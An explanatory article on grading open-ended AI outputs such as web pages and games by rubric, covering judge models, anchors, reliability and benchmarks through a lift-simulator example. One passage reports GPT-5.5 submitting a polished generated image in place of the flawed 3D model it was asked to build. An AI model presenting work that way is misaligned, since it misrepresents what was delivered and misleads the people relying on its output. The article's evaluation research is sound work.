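# Grading open-ended AI outputs on several criteria: aesthetics, correctness and implementation complexity

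## What it means to grade an open-ended output

Besides answering questions, language models now produce artefacts, which are finished things such as web pages, games, slide decks, posters and spreadsheets, made in response to a request. Most of these requests have no answer key, so a rater has to judge how good the artefact is, usually on several named qualities, or criteria, such as correctness or visual appeal. The rater can be a person or a language model, which is then called a judge model. Developers use the grades to compare models. Much of the vocabulary comes from the marking of school essays, where examiners have argued over the same difficulties for more than a century.

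### Why there is no answer key

An open-ended request can be met by many different outputs, unlike a multiplication, which has one right answer, or a patch to a program, which either passes the test suite or fails it. For example, thousands of different pages would satisfy a request for a small web page that simulates a lift (an elevator). One might show a single car and four floors, and another a whole tower with queues of passengers. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that build such things, treats this as the defining feature of a creative artefact: it permits "multiple goal-satisfying realizations".

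A reference solution is of limited use in grading an open-ended output. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) describes how early benchmarks for generated web pages measured how closely a page resembled a reference screenshot or program. That works when the task is to copy a design, but when the task is to make a lift simulator, it marks down every good page that looks different from the reference.

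People also want several things from an artefact at once, and an attempt can satisfy some of them and miss others. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists what a user wants from a filled-in spreadsheet: the headers they asked for, no edits to sheets they did not mention, a layout a person can act on, and no claims that the data fail to support. In a plainer example, the programmer Simon Willison notes in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026) that models could produce something that looked like a game well before they could produce one that was fun to play.

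Liu and colleagues at Tencent had 17 models build an application for each of 369 user requests and scored the results on visual aesthetics, usability and fit to the request. Across individual applications, aesthetics and usability correlated at only 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. They also compared the automated scores with human votes on pairs of applications. Among the 50 pairs with the widest gaps in overall score, the scores and votes disagreed on one. The voter chose an application that had a polished interface but crashed on its main function, while the automated scores favoured a plainer one that worked. Unless the voter never reached the crash, it is hard to call either verdict a mistake without deciding how much a crash should count against good looks.

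### Kinds of grade

Holistic grading gives an output one overall grade. For example, a rater might use a lift simulator for two minutes and give it 4 out of 5. Analytic grading gives a separate grade for each criterion, so the same rater might give the simulator 5 for looks and 2 for correctness. A holistic rater can weigh everything together, but nobody else can see how. Analytic grades record where the simulator was strong and weak, but someone has to choose the criteria beforehand and, if they want a single number, combine the grades afterwards.

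Raters can also either grade one artefact on its own, which is an absolute rating, or decide which of two artefacts for the same prompt is better, which is a pairwise comparison. In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, professional designers give absolute ratings to landing pages on ten dimensions without knowing which model made them. Visitors to the public site Code Arena make pairwise comparisons when they vote between two applications by different models. Either method can be holistic or analytic, since a rater can judge a page's overall quality or only its looks. Absolute ratings let people compare pages that no rater saw side by side, provided that all raters use the scale in the same way. Pairwise comparison needs no scale, but a win over a very bad page is weak evidence of quality.

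Evaluators write a rubric to keep the meaning of each grade consistent. The rubric lists the criteria, the possible grades and what earns each grade. Evaluators add anchors, which are descriptions or sample artefacts that define a given grade. For example, the anchor for a 3 in correctness might be "the lift answers every call, but sometimes passes a waiting passenger first".

Grades can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between artefacts rather than from error. If four-fifths of the variation among the grades of fifty lift simulators comes from the simulators and one-fifth from raters' inconsistency, reliability is 0.8. A grade is valid if it measures the quality it is named after. If raters see only screenshots, their "correctness" grades mostly measure looks, however closely the raters agree, so high reliability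 does not guarantee validity. In traditional test theory, though, validity requires reliability, because a grade that is mostly noise cannot measure any quality well.

### Three lift simulators

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each receive the prompt "Build a one-page lift simulator". Raters grade each page from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, correctness and complexity, where 5 on complexity means the most elaborate build.

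Model A's page has a glass tower with six cars, animated passengers and a live chart of waiting times, but the cars fail to respond to some calls and sometimes travel with their doors open. Model B's page has one grey shaft, four floors and a lift that works correctly. Model C's page has two cars and a tidy design, but a car occasionally takes a longer route than it needs to.

| Model | Aesthetics | Correctness | Complexity |
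|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |

From highest to lowest, the models rank A, C, B on aesthetics and complexity, and B, C, A on correctness. No model is therefore at least as good as another on every criterion, and choosing a winner requires a view about which criteria matter more. A 5 for complexity also may not be a good thing, since some users would prefer a smaller program.

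Real results show the same pattern. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 led on usability, GPT-5.6 Sol on aesthetics and Kimi K3 on fit to the request, so none of the three beat another on every dimension. Opus 5 scored above GLM-5.2 on all three dimensions, so it ranks higher under any rule that rewards higher scores. The order of the three leaders, however, depends on the rule. Liu and colleagues standardised the three dimensions and weighted them equally, which put Opus 5 first.

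### From a prompt to a ranking

Model A's 2 for correctness reflects the grading process as well as the model, because grading takes several stages and each can distort the score.

The prompt left open how many lifts and floors there should be and how sophisticated the lift must be. Such gaps are normal. Of the 369 requests that Liu and colleagues took from real use, 63.4% were not fully specified, and the median length was 105 characters. Suppose a lift answers calls strictly in the order people pressed the buttons, passing waiting passengers on the way. Whether that is an error depends on how the rater interprets the prompt, and two raters can interpret it differently before either has opened the page.

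The artefact is one sample of what the model might have built, so on another attempt model A might have built a lift worth a 4. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for whole web applications. It had three models build each of six applications five times and graded every build once. Separately, it froze a set of finished applications and regraded each one five times. Differences between builds accounted for 92.5%, 92.1% and 73.5% of the variation for the three models, and regrading accounted for the rest. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 does not eliminate differences between attempts. In *WatchPoint* (2026), the same coding model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of them (11.5%) passed on one attempt and failed on the other.

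Sometimes a model produces nothing to grade. The website *Make No Mistakes* shows what many models built from one short request for a to-do app, and warns that these are single samples, not a ranking. At the highest reasoning setting, the Claude models on the site used their entire output budget on reasoning and never began the file. An evaluator must then decide whether to give a missing page the lowest grade or leave it out of the average. Tran and colleagues counted every test as failed when an application did not start.

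A grade also depends on what the rater gets to see. A screenshot of model A's tower would justify its 5 for aesthetics but show nothing about the doors. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a worse case, from a job that called for a 3D model of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A rater who saw only the picture would have graded that instead of the 3D model.

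Who does the rating matters too. Tran and colleagues had three people and four models carry out the same checks on 18 applications, marking each step as a pass or a fail. The people agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. Three of the judge models agreed with the people on 83.7% to 87.5%. The remaining one, GPT-5.2, managed between 31.8% and 48.0%, so a team that had happened to pick it would have published very different results for the same applications. (These are raw percentages, with no allowance for agreement by luck.)

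A careful rater can still go wrong with a poor rubric. Hasanbeig and colleagues, at Microsoft, illustrate this with an invented spreadsheet task: add a column of sales totals to one sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric's three criteria cover the new column, the sums and the untouched sheets. One attempt fills the column with formulas. Another pastes in the computed numbers, which will be out of date as soon as someone edits the sales figures. Both get full marks because the rubric is incomplete, with no criterion that separates formulas from pasted numbers. A third attempt has the right formulas but restyles a heading on a different sheet. The criterion for untouched sheets is uncheckable as written, because it doesn't specify whether restyling counts as a change, so the verdict depends on the judge.

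Hasanbeig and colleagues name two further defects. A criterion is unfair if it penalises work that meets the request, as a lift rubric would if it required three cars. A criterion fails to discriminate if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, though they warn against deleting such criteria automatically, because one that every attempt passes may still be an important safeguard. The choice of rubric had a sizeable effect in their experiments on real spreadsheet tasks. With a rubric that a model had written from the task and the source spreadsheet alone, the judge model passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs. With rubrics from their own method, which draws on attempted solutions and the benchmark's reference answer, it still passed 29.5%.

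Grading turns a judgement into a number, and raters differ in severity, meaning that some tend to give lower grades than others to the same work. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, using the same applications and recorded evidence, the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with 130 of the 136 possible pairs staying in the same order. A usability score of 70 therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it, even when different judges rank the models similarly.

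The last stage turns scores into a ranking, usually by averaging over many prompts. Both the choice of prompts and the size of the error matter. Wang and colleagues examined the August 2026 standings of Design Arena, a public leaderboard built on pairwise votes. Among the coding agents, Kimi K3 was at or near the top for web apps, slides and mobile apps but only at the 54.3rd percentile for native Android apps, a drop that a single overall rank would have hidden. In the main results of Tran and colleagues, the top two models scored 61.8% and 57.6%. A ranking places one above the other even though the gap is smaller than the standard error of either score.

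### From essays to artefacts

Examiners faced most of these problems with essays. *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, by Huot, traces the complaint that essay marks are unreliable to a 1912 report by the researchers Starch and Elliott. In 1941 the College Board, which runs admission tests for American universities, dropped essays under wartime pressure, and much testing of writing over the next two decades consisted of multiple-choice questions on grammar and usage. In England, the county of Devon began in 1939 to pool four teachers' overall marks for each essay in its secondary-school entrance examination.

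*The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition* (Coward, 1950) compared the examination's existing grading method, which Coward called "atomistic", with a "holistic" one in which the reader judged the composition as a whole. Critics had said the existing method was unreliable and missed the most important parts of writing ability, so Coward set out to learn which method was more reliable and whether both measured the same abilities.

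*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) showed how unreliable unguided grading could be. In the study, 53 distinguished readers, among them English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, graded 300 essays by first-year college students, using nine possible grades. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation was random error or private taste. The rest showed a core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards.

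Testing specialists responded with a procedure in which readers trained together on anchor essays, graded independently, and had their grades combined. Huot credits a 1966 study by Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman with showing how to reach acceptable agreement this way. He stresses that the people who developed holistic scoring came from educational measurement and wanted reliable scores, and that English scholars had no major part in it. Analytic schemes developed during the same period. In *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading of the American History Advanced Placement* (1966), Coffman and Kurfman had four readers try both approaches on an examination question, one of which gave each paper three separate scores. A 1969 study of student writing at the City University of New York used a guide with five criteria, from ideas to punctuation, and three levels for each, which is close to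 a modern rubric.

People who evaluate language models have adopted the tools of essay marking, but they largely regard holistic scoring as unreliable, whereas examiners adopted it for its reliability. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe holistic judging by models as unstable and biased by the order and length of the answers, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) refers to "the holistic, high-variance judgment that rubrics were meant to avoid". The two groups probably disagree partly because "holistic" refers to two different practices. The holistic scoring that examiners adopted involved training, anchors and more than one reader per essay. A judge model asked to mark a web page out of ten has none of these, and is closer to Diederich's 53 readers.

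Analytic schemes for artefacts now range from short checklists to long inventories. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated web pages, gives its human raters 16 items on functionality and aesthetics, from concrete ones such as a browser console free of errors to open ones such as colour harmony. *DuMateBench* (2026) covers documents, images, programs and web pages with 2,308 criteria, an average of between eleven and twelve per task. Each criterion has a weight and anchored levels from 0 to 4, and about a third concern whether the artefact contains everything the task required. A language model drafts these rubrics before any system has produced an output.

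## Choosing criteria and writing the rating scale

The three lift simulators were graded on three criteria, using five levels. The request did not require this scheme, and an evaluator could instead have used thirty yes/no questions or a single overall grade. Each option makes some differences between pages easier to see and hides others, and real benchmarks use very different schemes.

### Which criteria to have

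Benchmarks for generated web pages use anywhere from a single pass rate to two dozen measures. *WebCraftBench* (Liu and colleagues) uses three criteria, while *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark with the same first author, uses 24 metrics in nine groups. A short list is quick to apply, but a low grade on it shows little about what went wrong. A long list gives more detail, but one fault may lower a page's score on several measures.

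Baidu's *Cookie-Bench* uses functionality and aesthetics as its criteria, which are meant to be broad enough to suit any page and distinct enough that each failure belongs under only one. It divides interactivity between the two, so a menu that opens the wrong panel loses points for functionality and one that opens with a jerk loses them for aesthetics.

Evaluators can test two criteria for overlap by grading many artefacts on both and correlating the grades. The result depends on whether they correlate the grades of individual artefacts or each model's average grades. In WebCraftBench, the correlation between aesthetics and usability was 0.36 across individual applications, but 0.85 across the 17 models when Liu and colleagues first averaged each model's grades over all its applications. Averaging evens out the variation between single attempts and leaves general ability, which tends to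 raise both grades. Someone who only wants to rank models could therefore usually drop one of the two criteria, but they would miss the exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on aesthetics but sixth on usability, and MiniMax-M3 was near the average on aesthetics but last on usability.

Noisy grades lower the correlation between two criteria, so a low correlation does not prove that the criteria are distinct. In classical test theory, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both grades had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.36 would imply a true correlation of 0.72. A rater who likes the look of a page may also grade everything else about it generously, so grades on distinct criteria can still be highly correlated.

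It therefore helps to look for artefacts that score high on one criterion and low on the other. Aesthetics and complexity are different criteria, but three lift simulators were too few to show it, because they ranked in the same order on both. A simulator with forty floors and eight cars could be ugly, and one with a single shaft could be beautiful.

### Yes/no checks or graded levels

The human raters in *Cookie-Bench* answer yes or no to 16 items. Nine concern functionality, including whether the page loads, its logic works and its layout works on a phone, and seven concern aesthetics. Two further sub-items cover the page's language and a count of its features. A page's score on each criterion is the share of the relevant items it passes, so raters don't have to decide whether it deserves a 6 or a 7.

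The drawback is that every item counts equally. Some button presses in Model A's lift simulator have no effect, so it would fail the item on logic and probably the one on feedback. If it passed the other seven, its functionality score would be 7/9, or 78%, which is hard to reconcile with a 2 out of 5 for correctness.

The Baidu team therefore gave its judge model a different scale, with one overall grade from 0 to 8 for functionality and another for aesthetics. The team thought that a good reviewer weighs failures by their seriousness instead of counting them, as a checklist does. To validate the judge, the team collected human ratings of 528 pages, which four models had made for 132 requests, and checked whether people and the judge put pairs of pages in the same order. They matched on 61.6% of pairs for overall quality, 52.9% for functionality and 54.6% for aesthetics. Ties counted as a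 third outcome, so random guessing would match a third of the time. The agreement is modest, and the human ratings are hard to interpret because the paper describes those for functionality and aesthetics as eight-point scores in one place and as averages of the yes/no items in another. For overall quality, people ranked the pages, because a pilot study had found this easier for them than giving absolute scores.

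A weighted tree of checks can account for how serious each failure is while still using yes/no judgements. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used this method to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric starts with the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper, then divides it into smaller parts until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each of these final items, which total 8,316 across the 20 papers. The score of each larger part is the weighted average of the scores beneath it.

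A small tree for the lift simulator might give answering calls a weight of 3, door safety 2 and the floor display 1. If model A passed half the checks on calls, none of those on doors and all of those on the display, its score would be (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 42%. The tree also keeps a part's weight from depending on how many checks it has. In one PaperBench rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 final items check whether code ran, and only 22 check whether the results match the paper. In a flat list with equal weights, those 22 would make up about 1% of the score.

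Starace and colleagues checked their judge model against item-by-item human grades of attempts at five papers. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes items it should fail or fails items it should pass. Grading one attempt with the judge cost about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human expert.

With yes/no checks, raters must still decide how to mark an item that an artefact partly meets. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judge models with experts on 100 samples. When the experts marked an item as unmet, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they marked fewer items as met than the experts did, probably because the two groups treated partial success differently. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions from Brazilian universities, the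 judge's most common error was the opposite, passing an item that people had failed.

One remedy is to add a third grade for "partly met". *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on long research reports written by AI systems. Agreement between judge models and people fell from an F1 of 0.72–0.76 with two grades to about 0.53–0.57 with three. Some of that fall is inevitable, because three options allow more ways to disagree. Partial credit may still be worth having, but it makes grading less consistent.

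Those who prefer levels must also choose the length of the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the higher agreement on 0–5 did not come from forcing them into fewer categories. The items were texts rather than web pages, and the best scale differed between types of task, so the result is only a reason to start with a short scale and test it.

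### Shared criteria or criteria for each task

Shared criteria can be reused for the next task and allow comparison across tasks, but they fit some artefacts badly. *WebCoderBench* uses both shared criteria and a checklist for each task. Its 1,572 tasks and their checklists come from real users' requests, and the checklists are used for three of the 24 metrics. The other 21 metrics are the same for every page and come from public standards, such as Google's Lighthouse audit of web pages, and from a company's internal guidelines.

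One of these shared metrics penalises empty space. A program finds the largest blank rectangle in a screenshot, and the score is ten times the square root of the percentage of the page outside it. A page with a blank rectangle covering 64% of its area gets 60 out of 100. But one of the benchmark's example requests is for a timer with "a minimalist design", so a page could satisfy the user's checklist and lose marks on the shared metric for the same feature. Another metric rewards code comments, which the user of a lift simulator won't see.

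A shared metric can also have nothing to measure in some outputs. Liu, Fu and colleagues tested twelve language models, and for each one, more than 90% of pages received no score for image and video quality, mostly because they had no images or videos. The researchers left these pages out of the average, which is fairer than giving them zero but leaves few pages in each average. GLM-4.5's media score, the best of the twelve, was based on 147 pages.

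*Cookie-Bench* compromises by having its human raters use the same 16 items throughout, while the standard for passing each one depends on which of 14 kinds of page they are rating, such as a game, a map, a blog or a dashboard. Constant motion, for example, might be fine in a game but not in a blog. Raters also do not penalise faults of the test environment, such as a shop's missing payment service or the lack of a server to receive a form. They do penalise the absence of a feature that the model could have built inside the browser, for example with made-up data.

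An exempt item is left out of the score, so a page that passes seven of the eight remaining items gets 88%, rather than the 78% it would get if the exempt item counted as a failure. This avoids penalizing the model for problems caused by the sandbox, but two pages made for the same request may be scored on different items.

Task-specific criteria avoid the problem of poor fit, but someone has to write them for every task. WebCraftBench has 5,088 criteria for its 369 requests, an average of 13.8 each, with a range of 2 to 77. They cover only what the user asked for, and current models deliver most of that. The 17 models met, on average, between 87.2% and 97.6% of the functional criteria, a spread of 10.4 percentage points. Their average aesthetics scores, which use graded levels and aspects shared across requests, had a spread of 26.8 points. Task-specific criteria are good at catching a model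 that ignores its instructions, but much worse at distinguishing an adequate application from an excellent one.

Sharma and colleagues try to cover more of that upper range. Their rubrics include points that an informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. They also separate mandatory criteria from optional ones and give negative weights to errors and digressions. The drawback is that the rubric writer has to decide what the user would have wanted.

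### Writing anchors

The judge model in *Cookie-Bench* uses anchors for its 0–8 scales. On functionality, an 8 means the page fully meets every requirement. A 5 means the core works but some key features are missing or wrong, for example a simulator that does not update when the user changes its settings. A 3 means the core logic is incomplete, and a 0 means the page is blank or irrelevant.

On aesthetics, a 5 is clean professional work and a 1 is raw, unstyled HTML. The anchors for an 8 include Apple's website and the dashboard of the payments company Stripe. Real examples are easier to picture than adjectives, but these come from one school of design, and the companies can redesign them at any time. The instructions also require purposeful, sophisticated animation for a 7 or above. Taken literally, this prevents a beautiful page that doesn't need animation from scoring that high.

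The full scale below rates the correctness of a lift simulator. The rater makes 20 calls from a fixed list, some of them while the cars are moving.

| Grade | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | The cars answer all 20 calls, travel only with their doors closed, and stop for every waiting passenger they reach who is going their way. |
| 4 | As for 5, but a car sometimes takes a longer route than it needs to. |
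| 3 | The cars answer all 20 calls with their doors closed, but sometimes pass a waiting passenger who is going their way. |
| 2 | The cars ignore some calls or sometimes travel with open doors, but complete most trips. |
| 1 | The cars complete half the trips or fewer, or the page does not load. |

On this scale, model A gets 2, model B gets 5 and model C gets 4, as before. Suppose a fourth model builds a page on which the car goes promptly to every floor that calls it, stops, and leaves without ever opening its doors. The page meets every condition for a 5 even though nobody can get in, because the car answers all 20 calls, travels only with its doors closed and stops for everyone on the way.

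The scale also fails on a fifth page, this time by scoring it too low. The page's two lift cars coordinate, so one passes a waiting passenger because the other is a floor away and will arrive sooner. This is sensible behaviour in a building with several lifts, but the page gets a 3, a lower score than model C's page.

Both failures arise because the anchors describe signs of a working lift instead of its purpose. An evaluator could fix both by requiring that the cars carry each passenger from the floor where they called to the floor they chose, and allowing a car to pass someone if another car collects them at least as soon. But the rater would then have to follow individual passengers and compare waiting times, which is slower and easier to get wrong, and some simulators have call buttons but no passengers. Anchors for an open-ended task probably always need this kind of revision, so it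 is worth trying a draft scale on a few strange artefacts before grading begins.

### What evidence a rater must cite

In WebCraftBench, a language model grades aesthetics and usability in three rounds. It first acts as an advocate and lists the application's strengths, then acts as a critic and lists the defects. In both roles it must cite concrete observations and doesn't give a grade. In the third round it acts as a judge, checks these claims against the evidence, discards the unsupported ones and adds anything the first two rounds missed. It then chooses a base score from 0 to 5 and adjusts it up or down for each of seven aspects. For usability, these include whether the core operations work, how quickly the application responds and whether the user can recover from a mistake. A total below 0 becomes 0, and one above 5 becomes 5.

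The judge repeats the last step five times. Liu and colleagues discard the highest and lowest scores and multiply the average of the other three by 20. Scores of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.5 would give 68 out of 100, and the stray 4.5 would have no effect.

Compared with a single round, this procedure lowered average scores by 15.5 points for aesthetics and 8.5 for usability, and it spread out applications that had been bunched near the ends of the scale. The harsher scores distinguish more between applications, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is for the whole system, whose overall scores agreed with human preferences on 168 of 197 pairs of applications (85.3%). Agreement was 73.8% for pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 90.9% for the rest. Six annotators had reviewed and corrected the human votes beforehand,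 so the votes reflected considered opinions more than first reactions.

The rules of evidence also determine how to score features that the agent exploring the page never tried. If the code behind a button looks broken and the agent never pressed it, the judge in *Cookie-Bench* still deducts points, unless the recorded session shows the button working. In WebCraftBench, an untested path counts neither for nor against usability. But when its judge checks whether an application meets the request, it may pass only features that it has evidence for, so a working feature that the agent never found can count as missing.

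An example in *Cookie-Bench* shows why exact citations are useful. Claude Opus 4.7 built a platform game in response to the request "Super Mario". The judge first gave it 8 for functionality from the code and a screenshot, then lowered the grade to 7 on the grounds that the character could not jump far enough to clear the first gap. But the published log of the agent's 27 actions contains only two jumps, both before the agent had moved the character to the edge of the gap. The judge may have inferred the fault from the video, but a reader could check the claim if the judge had been required to name the action in which the jump fell short.

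A strict rule that critics must cite evidence favours faults that are easy to locate. A critic can point to overlapping text or a button that doesn't work, but the dullness of a page isn't in any single place.

### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics written by experts take the most work. For each paper in PaperBench, two research engineers drafted a rubric and one of the paper's original authors checked it, which took many tens of hours per paper. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes how OpenAI developed HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote the rubrics, whose criteria fall under five broad headings. Sharma and colleagues give an F1 of 0.709 for the match between HealthBench's judge model and physicians, which is lower than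 PaperBench's 0.83, although the two figures come from quite different material.

Drafting criteria with models takes much less human work. In WebCraftBench, three models each drafted a checklist for every request, one of them merged the drafts by majority vote, and human experts checked the result. A majority vote removes eccentric criteria, but it also removes any good criterion that only one model proposed. Sharma and colleagues avoided model drafts because they feared that a draft would sway the people reviewing it. Their 101 rubrics and the rest of the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task. Their worry is reasonable, since the model-written spreadsheet rubrics passed 42.6% of wrong outputs, though no human had reviewed those rubrics.

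Experts in the subject don't necessarily know what matters to users. Liu, Fu and colleagues set the weights of their metrics by surveying staff at a company, and kept 141 responses. The whole group gave visual quality 9.0% of the total weight, while the two designers in it gave 20.8%. A survey with more designers would have produced a different benchmark. The survey also asked people what they valued in general, without showing them finished pages, and their choices between real pages may not match their stated priorities.

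### Do finer criteria make grading more objective?

The usual argument for long checklists is that replacing one broad question with many specific ones should stop the grade from depending on who gives it. "Is this a good lift simulator?" is a matter of opinion, whereas "Does the car come when someone calls it from floor 3?" has a factual answer.

However, people can disagree even on small questions. In *BLUEX v2*, two people who applied yes/no criteria to exam answers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts applied yes/no criteria to answers for 101 tasks, and their kappa was only 0.589. The better judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Since both studies used yes/no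 criteria, the difference in kappa probably came from how much interpretation each criterion needed. For example, it is easier to judge whether an answer "mentions the year of the treaty" than whether it "adequately explains the main risk".

Even when raters agree on every check, the choice of checks is still partly subjective, and an equally competent rubric writer would have chosen different ones. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. Publishing a rubric at least lets other people criticise those choices, which they cannot do with an unexplained 4 out of 5.

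More seriously, a set of checks can omit something the whole output needs in order to work. The Super Mario game had gravity, enemies, coins and a jump button, and would have passed a check for each. If the jump really was too short for the first gap, the player could not get any further. An evaluator can add a check for that gap, but the next game may fail in a way that nobody listed. Checks are most reliable when the requirements are known in advance and each is necessary on its own, as with the headers and formulas of a spreadsheet, and least reliable for qualities that depend on how the parts fit together, such as whether a game is fun.

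How finely to divide a criterion also depends on the rater. Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable judge needs a less detailed breakdown, so some of the detail in current rubrics compensates for weak judges, and evaluators could remove it as judges improve. An evaluator can also ask for one overall grade alongside the checks and look at the artefacts where the two disagree. If a lift simulator passes every check but gets a 1 overall, it probably has a serious fault that the checks missed, such as doors that never open.

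## Correctness when many answers are acceptable

An artefact is correct if it does everything the request states or plainly implies. The further it falls short, the lower its grade. Model A, for example, got 2 out of 5.

Raters easily confuse correctness with completeness, usability or polish. An artefact is complete if every requested part is present, whether or not it works. Model A's page is complete, since it has lift cars, doors and call buttons, but it is incorrect because the cars don't respond to some calls. Usability is how easily people can get the artefact to do its job. If a lift responds to every call but its buttons are tiny, the page is correct but annoying to use. Polish is refinement beyond what the job needs, such as smooth animation.

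Being usable is a much lower standard than being fully correct. In *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 111 browser games from detailed specifications, and a judge agent played each one. The judge rated a game excellent if it fully met the main requirements, usable if it was playable but had lesser defects, and unusable otherwise. Of the games built by the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, 76.9% were usable or better, but only 20.2% were excellent.

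### What a request states, implies and leaves open

An explicit requirement is stated in the request. An implied requirement is one that a reasonable reader would expect without being told. Everything else is a free choice and should not affect the correctness grade. For the prompt "Build a one-page lift simulator", ten possible features fall into these categories as follows.

| Feature | Kind | Reason |
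|---|---|---|
| Everything is on one page | Explicit | The prompt says so |
| A lift moves between floors | Explicit | This is what "lift simulator" means |
| The user can call the lift, and it comes | Implied | A simulator needs some input, and calling is what people do with lifts |
| The doors open at stops and stay closed in between | Implied | Every ordinary lift does this |
| The user can see which floor the lift is on | Implied | Otherwise nobody can follow the simulation |
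| The lift stops for passengers on its way | Implied, but arguable | Most modern lifts do, though some simple ones take one call at a time |
| The layout works on a phone | Free, but arguable | Many people browse on phones, but the prompt names no device |
| The number of floors and cars | Free | Any building will do |
| Animated passengers | Free | The lift works without them |
| A chart of waiting times | Free | Useful to an engineer, but nobody asked for it |

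Only two of the ten are explicit, so most of the grade depends on what the rater thinks the prompt implies. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) settle such cases empirically in *TestJack*, an automated audit of coding benchmarks. They write a test for the unstated requirement and count how many models usually fail it. If at most half do, they treat the requirement as implied, since most models worked it out unaided. If more than half do, they attribute the failures to the prompt and excuse them. They don't excuse failures on explicit requirements, however many models fail.

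For the lift simulator, the test would count stopping for passengers as an implied requirement if four out of five models built it without being told. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, a model may infer a requirement but not implement it because benchmarks rarely reward untested behaviour, and several models may misread the task in the same way. Asking a few dozen people what they expect of a lift simulator would avoid both problems, but it would cost more.

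The word "plainly" in the definition limits what raters can demand. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing agents on unstated expectations, gives the example of a user who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. A thoughtful assistant would consider letting emergency contacts through, but another user might want complete silence, so it is hard to call the literal response incorrect.

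### Ways of checking

A rater could use an automated test to check whether the elevator cars on model A's page answer calls. The test is a script that opens the page, presses the call button on floor 3, waits ten seconds and checks that the floor display reads 3. It takes almost no effort to repeat, but it checks only what its author thought of.

Yao and colleagues measured how much such tests miss, using 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. An agent looked for requirements that each solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted against a solution only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the solutions broke a requirement, with the share ranging from 7.6% to 53.6% across the benchmarks. In one task, a program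 had to produce compressed snapshots, and the official test checked only that one was smaller than another. One solution cut the end off the compressed data, which passed the test but left the file unreadable.

A rater can also read the code to find the lines that implement each requirement and work out what they do. This can expose faults that rarely surface, such as a call that erases an earlier one if both arrive within the same second. However, code that looks right can still fail when it runs. In one game that You and colleagues examined, a version of Breakout by Kimi K2.5, the page loaded normally but an error in the physics engine broke the controls once play began.

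A rater using only screenshots taken before the game started would have missed that error too. Screenshots show whether the floor display is legible and whether text overlaps, which is hard to tell from code, but they cannot show that a car ignores calls.

The remaining method is for the rater to decide what the artefact should do, operate it and compare the result. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameCraft-Bench* that unreachable objectives and inactive enemies can't be detected until someone plays the game. In their benchmark, the agent that builds a game also submits recordings of mouse and keyboard input. A program replays these in a fresh copy of the game, and a judge model grades frames from the resulting video. The judge therefore doesn't have to work out how to play, but it misses any fault that the recorded input doesn't trigger.

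You and colleagues instead give their judge agent a browser and up to two hours to explore. On 43 games, the agent agreed with human reviewers about whether a game was usable 85.0% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 66.7% at the medium setting. It matched their exact label only half the time, mainly because it rated 12 games that they had called excellent as merely usable. The 20.2% figure for excellent games is therefore probably an underestimate.

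An agent that operates an artefact to test it can also mistake its own failures for the artefact's. *GUITester* (2026), a system that uses agents to look for defects in apps, sometimes reported pages as broken when they took six or seven seconds to load. Waiting longer would slow the testing and cause agents to miss glitches that last only milliseconds. Agents also can't perform some gestures, such as zooming in on a chart.

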